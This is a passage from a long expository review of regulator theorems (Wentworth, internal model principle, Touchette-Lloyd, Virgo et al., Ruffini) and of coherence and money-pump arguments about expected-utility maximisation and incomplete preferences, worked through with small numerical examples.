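Without minimality, in the sense of least stored information, storing X whole is just as good as storing the posterior. M must still separate different posteriors, so anyone who knows how S depends on X can compute the posterior from M, but they could also compute it from X. For example, a camera that saved every photograph of the sky would meet the remaining conditions, but we would hardly call its memory card a model of the weather. The claim that M matches the posterior one-to-one therefore depends on minimality.

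The smallest memory separates only those posteriors that call for different play in some game. If the only ticket costs 0.5, M needs just 1 bit and doesn't distinguish a 70% chance of rain from a 90% chance. If every ticket costs more than 0.9, the device should always decline and needs no memory. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* makes the related point that an agent with one fixed goal needs to model only the utility it can expect from its policies, not their full outcomes.

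Suppose the device learns the price in the evening, while it can still see the sky. It can then decide at once and store "buy" or "decline", so two memory states are enough even though both prices occur. Its memory contains a plan instead of a forecast. The second round prevents this, because the regulator must store its memory before it knows what it will have to decide. A single game with many possible actions can also make the regulator store a forecast. If the device had to report a number q and received a penalty of (q − S)², with S equal to 1 for rain and 0 otherwise, its best report would be the posterior probability of rain, so the stored plan would be the posterior.

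**Optimal play.** If we ignore performance, the smallest memory is no memory. Allowing a small amount of regret has a milder effect. Suppose the device in the same example merges cloudy and black skies into one state with a 0.8 chance of rain. This saves 0.5 bits, and the device still bets correctly on tickets that cost 0.5. On tickets that cost 0.8, it breaks even on average, while the best policy earns 0.025 per ticket. Since half the tickets cost 0.8, its average regret is 0.0125, compared with a best possible average profit of 0.0875.

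Whether this regret counts as small depends on how we measure it. If only one ticket in ten cost 0.8, the average regret would fall to 0.0025, less than 2% of the best possible profit. But on the 0.8 tickets alone, the device makes none of the profit it could have made, so its worst-case regret as a fraction of the best possible profit is 1. Exact optimality requires the best choice in every game, however rare, so a game that came up once in a million mornings would still force M to separate the two skies.

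The information bottleneck is a standard way to study such compromises, although it measures the loss in predictive information instead of utility. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, choose M to minimise

I(M; X) − β I(M; S),

where a larger β puts more weight on predicting S. In the rain example, merging cloudy and black skies saves 0.5 bits of memory and loses only about 0.023 bits of information about rain. The merged memory therefore scores better than the three-state one whenever β is below about 21. As β grows without limit, Shalizi and Crutchfield conclude, the method merges only inputs with identical posteriors, as in Wentworth's theorem. For a finite β, the best memory is usually random. The probability that an input goes to a given memory state falls as the input's posterior gets further from that state's, so inputs with similar posteriors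 often share a state.

### Applying it to neural networks

In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, several readers applied the theorem to machine learning. In one version, X is the training data, M is the network's weights, and Y is a new input that the network must classify without seeing the training data again. Wentworth expected the theorem to fit most architectures, but only after someone had carefully matched its variables to the parts of each one.

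One commenter thought the rich-games condition might not hold strictly, because no training set is so varied that every difference in the posterior changes the best behaviour. They suggested that, as training continues, a network will increasingly store all and only the information that has mattered to its performance so far. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem describes a regulator that is already optimal and minimal. The "only" part also assumes that storing unnecessary information puts the network at a disadvantage.

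Another commenter pointed out that a learner has only estimates of how X and Y are distributed. The smallest memory for those estimates could be overfitted, so it may be better to keep some information that seems useless now. In the rain example, a device that had only been offered tickets at 0.5 would not need to distinguish cloudy from black skies, and would bet badly when the first ticket at 0.8 appeared. The theorem avoids overfitting by evaluating the regulator under the true probabilities.

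A third suggestion was to use the theorem to search for M inside a system, by looking for the parts of its internal state that persist from the first round of data to the second. To show that such a memory matches the posterior, one would also have to check that inputs with different posteriors leave it in different states, and that inputs with the same posterior leave it in the same state. A system that just stored its data would pass the first check but fail the second.

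## Other theorems on regulation and internal models

Wentworth's theorem needs exact optimality, a minimal memory and a rich set of games. Four other results about regulation make different assumptions. The internal model principle (Francis and Wonham, 1976) concerns controllers that remove an error completely. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves a limit on what a controller can achieve without information about the system. Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can attribute beliefs to any successful regulator. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) assumes that short programs are more probable than long ones, and it is the only one of the four to use any kind of minimality.

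| Result | Performance it assumes | What it means by "model" |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model principle | No error in the long run, even if the controlled system changes | A copy of the process that generates the disturbance |
| Touchette and Lloyd | A larger fall in entropy than control without observation can achieve | Mutual information between controller and system |
| Virgo and colleagues | Staying in a set of good states forever | Beliefs that an observer can assign to the agent's states |
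| Ruffini | A simpler output with the regulator on than off | Information shared by the shortest programs for regulator and world |

### The internal model principle

Control engineers divide a control problem into three parts. The *plant* is the thing to be controlled, such as a room with a heater. The *exosystem*, which the controller can't influence, generates the disturbances and sometimes also the target that the plant should follow. The *controller* measures the error and acts on the plant. According to the principle, the controller must contain a copy of the exosystem if it brings the error to zero for every disturbance the exosystem can generate, and still does so after small changes in the plant.

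Take a room with a constant draught. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, u the heater's power and b the heater's strength. The temperature changes at the rate

dx/dt = −0.5x + bu − 2,

where the 2 is the draught. With the heater off, the room settles 4°C below its target.

A proportional controller sets the power in proportion to the error, u = −kx. If b = 1, the room settles at x = −2 / (0.5 + k), which is 2°C too cold for k = 0.5 and 0.1°C too cold for k = 19.5. It never settles exactly on target, because the heater would then be off.

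An integral controller instead changes the power at a rate proportional to the error, du/dt = −cx. The room can settle only at x = 0, because otherwise the power would still be changing. In this example it does settle for any positive b and c, with the power at 2/b.

The integral controller's copy of the exosystem is very simple. A constant draught has zero rate of change, and so does u when there is no error. A controller facing a disturbance that rises and falls at a fixed frequency would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

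When the error is zero, the controller receives no signal but must still cancel the disturbance, so its own dynamics must produce the cancelling signal. Draughts of different strengths take different amounts of heat to offset, so the controller must be able to hold its power at any constant level.

#### What robustness adds

Another controller could measure the draught directly and set u = 2. If b is exactly 1, this gives zero error without an integrator. But if the heater weakens to b = 0.8, the room settles 0.8°C below target, whereas the integral controller raises the power to 2.5 and removes the error. A requirement of exact regulation alone therefore allows controllers that rely on a calibration that happens to be right, while a requirement of robustness excludes them.

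Robustness can also require more copies of the exosystem. Suppose a draught cools one room by 4°C and the next by 2°C. A single integrator that responds to the first room could run both heaters, with the second always at half the power of the first. Both rooms would reach their targets, but if the second heater lost half its strength, the second room would stay 1°C too cold. A second integrator that responds to the second room would fix this. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) proves more generally that a stabilising controller regulates robustly if and only if it contains one copy of the exosystem for each dimension of the output.

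The controller needs to copy only the part of the exosystem's behaviour that doesn't die away by itself. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) points out that it needs this copy even when there are no disturbances and it only has to follow a changing target.

#### Dropping exactness

The conclusion fails once we allow any error, however small. The proportional controller has no memory, so it can't contain a copy of anything that evolves over time, but a large enough k brings the room's temperature as close to the target as we like. In practice, delays and sensor noise limit how large k can be. Ruffini gives the on/off thermostat as another example. It lacks an integrator and keeps the temperature cycling around the target, which is good enough for most homes.

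The principle also requires the controller to model less of the plant than the word "model" suggests. The integral controller has no estimate of the heater's strength or of how fast the room loses heat, so it has no world model. Its designer only had to know that heating raises the temperature and choose the sign of c accordingly.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl et al., 2025) restates the principle for systems with discrete states, without needing linear equations. Here a model is a map that assigns a controller state to each state of the exosystem, uses every controller state, and continues to hold as both systems change. The map can merge states, so, like the unheated cellar, a controller with only one state satisfies the definition trivially, whatever the exosystem.

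Baltieri and colleagues question two of the assumptions behind this version. One is that the controller stops responding to the plant once it has reached the target. A controller that keeps a room within a margin of its target despite noise violates this assumption, because it has to keep reacting to the noise. The other is that, in the long run, each exosystem state occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They find this hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can still show that the controller models the whole coupled system, including itself, but not that it models the exosystem.

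### The Touchette-Lloyd bound

The internal model principle says nothing about a controller that reduces disorder without removing it. Touchette and Lloyd's bound applies at every level of performance. Let X be the system's initial state, C the state of the controller, which determines its action, and X′ the system's state after the action. Control is *open-loop* if C is independent of X, and *closed-loop* if C depends on X. The LessWrong post *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) calls the two kinds of policy "blind" and "sighted". The bound is

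H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information about the system.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. Neither action changes the entropy, and choosing between them at random can't lower it, so B = 0. A controller that sees the lamp can flip the switch if the lamp is on and leave it alone if the lamp is off, so that the lamp always ends up off. This removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information.

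If the controller's sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the lamp ends up on 10% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy. The reduction is about 0.53 bits, again equal to the information from the sensor. The two can differ, however, if the lamp starts on only 20% of the time. The same controller then removes about 0.25 bits of entropy but gets about 0.36 bits of information from the sensor.

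#### The proof

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the controller is in a particular state c. On those occasions it does the same thing whatever the system's state, so it is in effect a blind policy applied to the distribution p(x | c). It can therefore lower the entropy by at most B:

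H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − B.

Averaging over c gives H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − B. Knowing C can't increase the average uncertainty about X′, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′ | C). Hence

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X | C) + B,

and H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information I(X; C).

The proof requires neither optimality nor minimality. A mediocre controller needs less information than a good one, but the inequality holds for both. Unnecessary information only makes the right-hand side larger.

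The bound also distinguishes two of the examples used against Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. In the building with one heater, always heating or always cooling leaves the entropy unchanged, so any reduction requires information about the weather. In the cellar, leaving the heating off removes all the entropy, so B is 1 bit and the controller needs no information. The same would be true of the lamp if it had a button that always turned it off.

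#### Why the baseline allows any starting distribution

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the bound with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees none of the picked string can lower the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94 at best. A player who sees its first two bits can lower the entropy to 4.63, and one who sees all five can lower it to 0.

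In this game B is 1 bit because, if the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player could remove the whole bit of entropy by entering 11111 every time. The bound is loose when all strings are equally likely, since a blind player then lowers the entropy by only 0.06 bits. A player who sees four bits and guesses the fifth lowers it by about 2.17 bits, but the bound proves only that this player has at least 1.17 bits of information.

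B has to cover every starting distribution for the proof to work, because p(x | c) can be very different from the distribution of X. The inequality would be false if the baseline were a blind player who faces the same starting distribution as the informed player. For example, suppose there are only two equally likely starting strings, and a wrong entry makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. A player who is told the starting string has 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind player is wrong half the time and raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. The inequality would then require the informed player to have about 3.5 bits of information.

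#### Information is not yet a model

Here "model" means only that the controller's state is correlated with the system's. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. For example, a player who sees the whole string and enters its opposite has 5 bits of information but never changes the output. The bound also doesn't require the controller to contain any information about the consequences of its actions.

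Low entropy is also not the same as success. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions. Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't work, because the average gain in utility can't exceed the gain from the best combination of starting state and action, and a blind policy can achieve that gain by always starting in that state and taking that action. The baseline is then at least as good as any sighted policy, so the inequality implies nothing about information.

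*Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026), a post from a research fellowship, instead measures how far the distribution of outcomes is from a goal distribution. In one example, an agent has to go out suitably equipped for the weather, and it can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home. Staying at home always gives the same outcome, failure, so a blind policy can reach zero entropy, and the Touchette-Lloyd bound proves nothing about an agent that nearly always succeeds. If we measure distance from the goal, staying at home no longer counts as good performance, and success does imply that the agent has information about the weather, though the inequality needs an extra correction term.

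A related bound compares what happens under the agent's policy with what would happen if its actions were independent of its observations. *Do-Divergence*, an Alignment Forum post, applies it to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door. The demon can get n molecules into one half of a container only if its actions have at least n bits of mutual information with its observations.

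### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Touchette and Lloyd's controller acts once, but in Virgo and colleagues' set-up the agent and its environment interact in a series of deterministic steps. The agent may see only part of its environment. An agent in state x takes an action that depends only on x. The environment then moves from state y to a new state and produces a sensor reading, and the agent's next state depends on x and the reading.

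An observer decides which combinations (x, y) are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then say that an agent in state x believes the environment to be in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Suppose a room warms by 1°C each minute if its thermostat is on and cools by 1°C if it is off. The sensor then reports "hot" at 21°C or above and "cold" at 19°C or below, and the thermostat switches off when the room is hot and on when it is cold. Starting from (on, 19), the system goes through (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20) and back to (on, 19). If R consists of these four combinations, a thermostat that is on "believes" that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and one that is off "believes" that it is at 20°C or 21°C.

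These beliefs change as a rational person's would. After a minute of heating, a room that was at 19°C or 20°C must be at 20°C or 21°C. If the sensor reports "hot", the room must be at 21°C. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief allows 21°C. If the sensor reports nothing, the room must be at 20°C, but the thermostat stays on and still believes "19°C or 20°C". This belief is vaguer than it could be given the evidence, but Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget information as long as it never rules out a state that is still possible.

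The key step is showing that the beliefs always update consistently if the system never leaves R. If the agent's belief allows y, then (x, y) is in R, so the next combination is also in R, which means the new belief allows the new state of the environment. The same argument works in reverse. Since every combination in R is good, the agent always "believes" that its goal is met.

#### How much success contributes

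Most of this doesn't depend on the agent regulating successfully. The system can never leave the set of all combinations, so that set satisfies the condition for consistent beliefs even if the agent regulates nothing, but the resulting beliefs rule out no states. Good regulation adds only that we can choose non-empty beliefs that also imply the goal is met.

The beliefs of a good regulator can be trivial too. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one belief, however complicated the door's surroundings are. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects change with the evidence and reflect real knowledge of the case. The theorem covers both, so we can't use it to determine which of them an agent resembles.

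The observer also supplies much of the model. To check that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent, the observer uses the fact that heating raises the temperature, which the thermostat itself does not infer. Different choices of R can give the same agent different beliefs, and Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Wentworth's theorem, by contrast, constrains the regulator's own memory.

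The theorem doesn't require minimality, but it does require the agent to succeed forever from at least one starting point. Virgo and colleagues say it's not obvious how to extend the result to random environments. They expect it to be straightforward to extend it to environments where several things can happen, without probabilities. But R would then have to succeed whatever happened, so a thermostat would fail if it was always possible, however unlikely, that a gust would push the room's temperature out of range.

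Baltieri and colleagues connect these beliefs to the internal model principle. They prove that a controller with a model in that principle's sense can also be interpreted as updating beliefs, but observations don't affect those beliefs. The controller no longer responds to the plant once it has reached its target, so the beliefs only follow the disturbance as it changes.

### Ruffini's algorithmic regulator

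Ruffini replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a typical random string of a million bits has no program much shorter than the string itself. Unlike entropy, K is defined for a single string and doesn't need a probability distribution.

The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange symbols for a fixed number of steps, and x is the output of the world during that time. The regulator is good if the output is more complex when it is switched off:

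Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on) > 0.

Like low entropy, this criterion doesn't require the output to be a desirable one.

The regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information. The amount they share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

where K(W, R) is the length of the shortest program that describes both. For example, if the world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the regulator 300 and the two together 1,200, they share 100 bits.

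#### The bound and its proof

Suppose we have observed x and know how complex the output is with the regulator off. Ruffini proves that the posterior probability of any particular pair of programs satisfies

P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language.

The proof starts from a prior that gives each program of length L a probability of 2^(−L). Observing x rules out every program that outputs anything else. The programs that remain have a total prior probability of about 2^(−K(x)), so the posterior probability of the pair (W, R) is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)).

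With the regulator off, the world's program produces the output by itself, so K(W) can't be much smaller than the output's complexity. Writing K(W, R) as K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R) then gives an upper bound of about 2^(M(W:R) − Δ − K(R)). K(R) is never negative, so we can drop it to get the stated bound.

Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information, but this doesn't follow. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most about K(R). If we keep the factor 2^(−K(R)), it cancels 2^M(W:R) completely, leaving a bound of about 2^(−Δ) for every pair, however much information the two programs share.

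A counterexample is a world that contains 1,000 random bits and outputs them one at a time, except that it outputs 0 whenever the regulator sends a 1. The regulator always sends a 1. Switching it on replaces 1,000 random bits with 1,000 zeros, so Δ is about 1,000, but the regulator's program is very short and shares almost no information with the world. Each such world has a posterior of roughly 2^(−1000), which is consistent with the bound. But there are 2^1000 of them, one for each string, so their total probability does not shrink as the strings get longer. Ruffini also states that M(W:R) falls at least k bits short of Δ with probability at most a constant times 2^(−k). This can't be true in general, because it would make these worlds exponentially unlikely as a group.

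#### What the preference for short programs contributes

A weaker claim does hold, which is that if two explanations of x have equally long programs for the world and equally long programs for the regulator, the one whose world and regulator share more information is more probable. Each additional shared bit shortens the joint program by one bit and so doubles the explanation's probability. This preference comes entirely from the prior, because shared information would make no difference if every pair of programs that outputs x were equally probable.

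Minimal program length therefore plays a different role here than minimality does in the earlier theorems. Conant and Ashby, and Wentworth, select the simplest of the optimal regulators. Ruffini's prior excludes no regulator but makes those with long programs less probable. He also identifies each machine with its shortest program, so a thermostat with thousands of lines of useless code counts as the short program that does the same thing. To apply the result to a real regulator, we would need a reason to think the process that produced the regulator favours short programs as strongly as the prior does.

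Even a large M(W:R) wouldn't show that the regulator uses the information it shares with W. If a building's records and its thermostat's memory contain the same random 500-bit serial number, the programs for the building and the thermostat share about 500 bits that have nothing to do with temperature.

Δ is also hard to measure, because no algorithm can compute K for every string. Ruffini suggests compressing the two outputs with the same file compressor and comparing the compressed lengths. Each length gives only an upper limit on K, so the difference between two such lengths can be larger or smaller than Δ. For example, an ordinary compressor can barely shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program generates them. If the unregulated world output those digits and a regulator turned them into zeros, Δ would appear very large when its true value was close to zero.

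## Coherence theorems and expected utility

The theorems about regulation conclude that a successful controller has, or can be read as having, some kind of model, while coherence theorems concern utility functions. The usual argument that capable agents maximise expected utility has two steps. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and a sufficiently capable agent won't make such choices. The most famous theorem in this area supports neither step, because it assumes nothing about how well the agent performs.

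### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied agents that choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
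- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

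To see how the axioms produce a utility function, suppose a parcel can arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost, and the agent prefers these outcomes in that order. Among gambles in which the parcel arrives today with probability q and otherwise gets lost, the agent prefers those with a higher q. At exactly one value of q, it is indifferent between the gamble and the parcel arriving tomorrow for certain. That value is the utility of "tomorrow" on a scale where "today" is 1 and "lost" is 0.

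Suppose the value is 0.9. In a lottery with equal chances of "today" and "tomorrow", we can replace "tomorrow" with the equivalent gamble. The parcel then arrives today with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, which is also the lottery's expected utility. We can reduce every lottery in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

The utility function can be recovered from the agent's preferences, but the agent need not store it or calculate with it. Leonard Savage later proved that the agent's probabilities can also be recovered from its preferences. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and may be wrong about the environment.

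Neither theorem involves losses. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) checked the results that AI safety researchers cite as coherence theorems and found none proving that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive.

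Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose every possible swap can be assigned the amount of money the agent would pay to make it. If these amounts never add up to a positive total over a series of swaps that returns the agent to where it started, the agent's preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Shah noted that it also assumes completeness, because it gives every swap a definite price. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had just left out an assumption, as people often do when they put a theorem into plain English.

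### Paying to go round in a circle

Arguments that an agent *should* satisfy the axioms usually take the form of money pumps, which are sequences of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with an academic who has three possible jobs. A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C because the extra prestige outweighs $500, but prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige.

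Suppose a dean charges a fee of 1 for each change of contract. The academic starts with contract A and pays 1 to swap it for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract but is 3 poorer, and ten such rounds would cost 30.

Now suppose we allow a loss of up to 0.3 per circuit. An academic who will pay 0.1 for each swap stays within this limit and still has cyclic preferences. The limit holds the fees to 3 over ten circuits, but only a limit of zero rules out the cycle. Even then, we must assume, as Gustafsson does explicitly, that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.

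A cap on the total loss over any number of circuits is much stricter. An academic who keeps paying 0.1 per swap will have lost more than 100 by the end of the 334th circuit. If the offers can go on forever and the fees never shrink, any finite cap rules out the cycle. An agent could also stay within the cap by refusing to pay once it had lost 100, but its preferences would then depend on its past losses.

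An agent can also avoid the loss by looking ahead. In the version that Gustafsson analyses, only the last swap has a fee. An academic who knows about all three offers can predict that anyone holding B would pay to get A back. Swapping C for B would therefore lead to A minus the fee, which is worse than C, so the academic stops at C and pays nothing.

Gustafsson avoids this by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for a fee to go away and leave the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for A, and if the academic refuses again, C for A. The academic would accept the last offer, and prefers B to C, so would accept B when it is offered. Refusing to pay the fee therefore leads to B. Because the academic prefers A minus a small fee to B, the academic pays to keep a job that was already secure.

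This shows that cyclic preferences lead to a loss in some possible situation. That is enough for Gustafsson, because he is asking what rationality requires, and he assumes that preferences that force a mistake in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. He adds that it doesn't matter how unlikely the situation is. But the likelihood matters a lot for predicting what natural selection or training will produce. A cyclic agent has no regret if nobody ever offers it the full cycle of trades, so selection will work against cyclic preferences only if agents face such offers, or other tasks that punish the same cycle, often enough for the losses to affect which agents survive.

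### Independence and continuity

Gustafsson gives a similar money pump against agents who violate independence. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. No utility function fits these preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > ½u($3m), but the second requires ⅓u($3m) > ⅔u($1m), which means u($1m) < ½u($3m).

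Suppose this agent has a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning the right to the coin toss, and so a one-in-three chance of $3 million. If the ticket wins, someone will offer $1 million in place of the toss, and the agent knows that it would accept. The ticket is therefore equivalent to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which the agent likes less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. So it will pay now to prevent the offer, although it could keep the same chance of $3 million for free by turning the offer down.

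He does not find a true money pump for continuity. His example is someone who would like a second candy bar but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get it, however small. Such a person will pay a fixed fee to remove any risk of death. They would almost always have survived without paying, but not always, so the loss is never certain.

The money pump against cycles works for any agent. But Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem uses all assume complete preferences. If his argument for completeness fails, most of the others fail too.

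### Agents that can't compare two options

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, it will prefer either pot once a dollar is added to it. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. Completeness rules out these gaps, so it is a stronger requirement than it looks. An agent that is forced to choose can still have gaps, because it can choose arbitrarily.

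Adding a dollar to one option is a common test for incomplete preferences, but it works only alongside certain rationality conditions. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness.

The simplest money pump against a gap uses an egg, A, and an album, B. The agent can't compare B with A or with A minus $1. It starts with A, and someone offers to swap it for B. Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. It may then accept an offer to swap B for A minus $1. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

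The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A minus $1 and keeps the album.

Thornley also argues that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy forbids X because X is worse than A. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if Y is worse than X, in which case Y is also worse than A by transitivity. But an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than A would have kept A.

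Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump meant to force the agent to lose. The agent again starts with A and gets up to four offers.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $1 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A minus $2 | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B minus $1 | Keeps A |

The argument uses a principle of precaution, on which an agent shouldn't pass up an option to face a later choice that could turn out worse and couldn't turn out better. At offer 4, the agent can't compare A with B minus $1, so it might choose either. It should therefore accept B at offer 3, since declining might leave it with B minus $1, and A is no better than B. At offer 2, it is then effectively choosing between A minus $2 and B, and again it might choose either. To avoid the risk of ending up with A minus $2, it should accept A minus $1 at offer 1,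 and so pay a dollar for an egg it already had.

Thornley's policy blocks this pump as well. An agent that has refused B won't accept B minus $1, so it can safely refuse all four offers and keep A. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but denies that it does. By offer 4, the agent can no longer get B, and he thinks an unavailable option gives it no reason to choose differently.

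That may be a good account of rationality, but it does little to predict which agents will survive. An agent that lets past options influence its choices, and therefore never loses money, does at least as well on these offers as an agent with complete preferences. If selection acts only on losses, it favours neither agent. The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so a limit on memory might favour complete preferences, but such a limit would be an additional assumption about minimality.

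Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, generalises the policy. His agent considers all the plans still open to it, discards any that it finds worse than another open plan or a plan available earlier, and may pick any of the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to decisions that involve chance.

Chance makes gaps harder to handle. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the first box. However the coin landed, the agent can't compare the contents of the two boxes. But the first box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the second, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires preferring the first box. An agent with gaps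 can have this preference if it has several utility functions and prefers one gamble to another whenever every function assigns it higher expected utility, because the extra dollar raises the first box's expected utility on all of them.

### Committees that leave gains on the table

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also avoid losses without memory if it swaps only for options it prefers to what it has. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes such an agent as a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. He shows that these committees can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. At the time, he considered them as good a model of an efficient system as a single utility function. A financial market, for example, can be hard to exploit even though no single utility function describes it.

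Four years later he changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), the two authors argue that the committee wastes opportunities. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. If both give up their vetoes, they still end up with anchovy half the time, but they get pepperoni the other half. David's expected utility rises from 2.25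 to 2.5 and John's from 1.75 to 2.

The bargain depends on how often each topping is offered. If pepperoni were offered three times as often as anchovy, David would give up more than John. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only 1/3, which again leaves the frequency of anchovy unchanged. They conclude that a system with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to more complete ones. They describe the argument as a sketch and note that it requires both members to expect the same offers.

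The example shows that the veto policy is dominated, but the improvement comes from planning ahead, which doesn't require complete preferences. Petersen's agent also compares whole plans, so it would reject the veto policy too. If the committee can randomise, any policy that can't be improved for one member without hurting the other maximises some weighted average of their utilities. In this example, the weights can be equal. So in any one game, a committee with an undominated policy behaves like a single expected utility maximiser. But if it later plays a game it did not foresee, it can use different weights without its policy being dominated in either game.

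Petersen asks how far his rule makes an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. He argues that an agent that knows all its future options picks arbitrarily among acceptable plans at the start, and that following the chosen plan doesn't change its preferences. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could have gone to the water instead. If the agent meets options it hadn't foreseen, the rule can force some of its later choices, but Petersen proves that under certain conditions other choices always stay arbitrary.

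A commenter objected that the agent then completes its preferences at time zero, and that people who want to be able to shut an agent down care about what it does, not which other plans it could have chosen. This is right about a single run, where an observer can fit a utility function to everything the agent does. Repeated runs can still reveal the gap. If the agent sometimes chooses B over A plus $1 and sometimes A over B plus $1, a single utility function would have to satisfy

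u(B) ≥ u(A + 1) > u(A) ≥ u(B + 1) > u(B),

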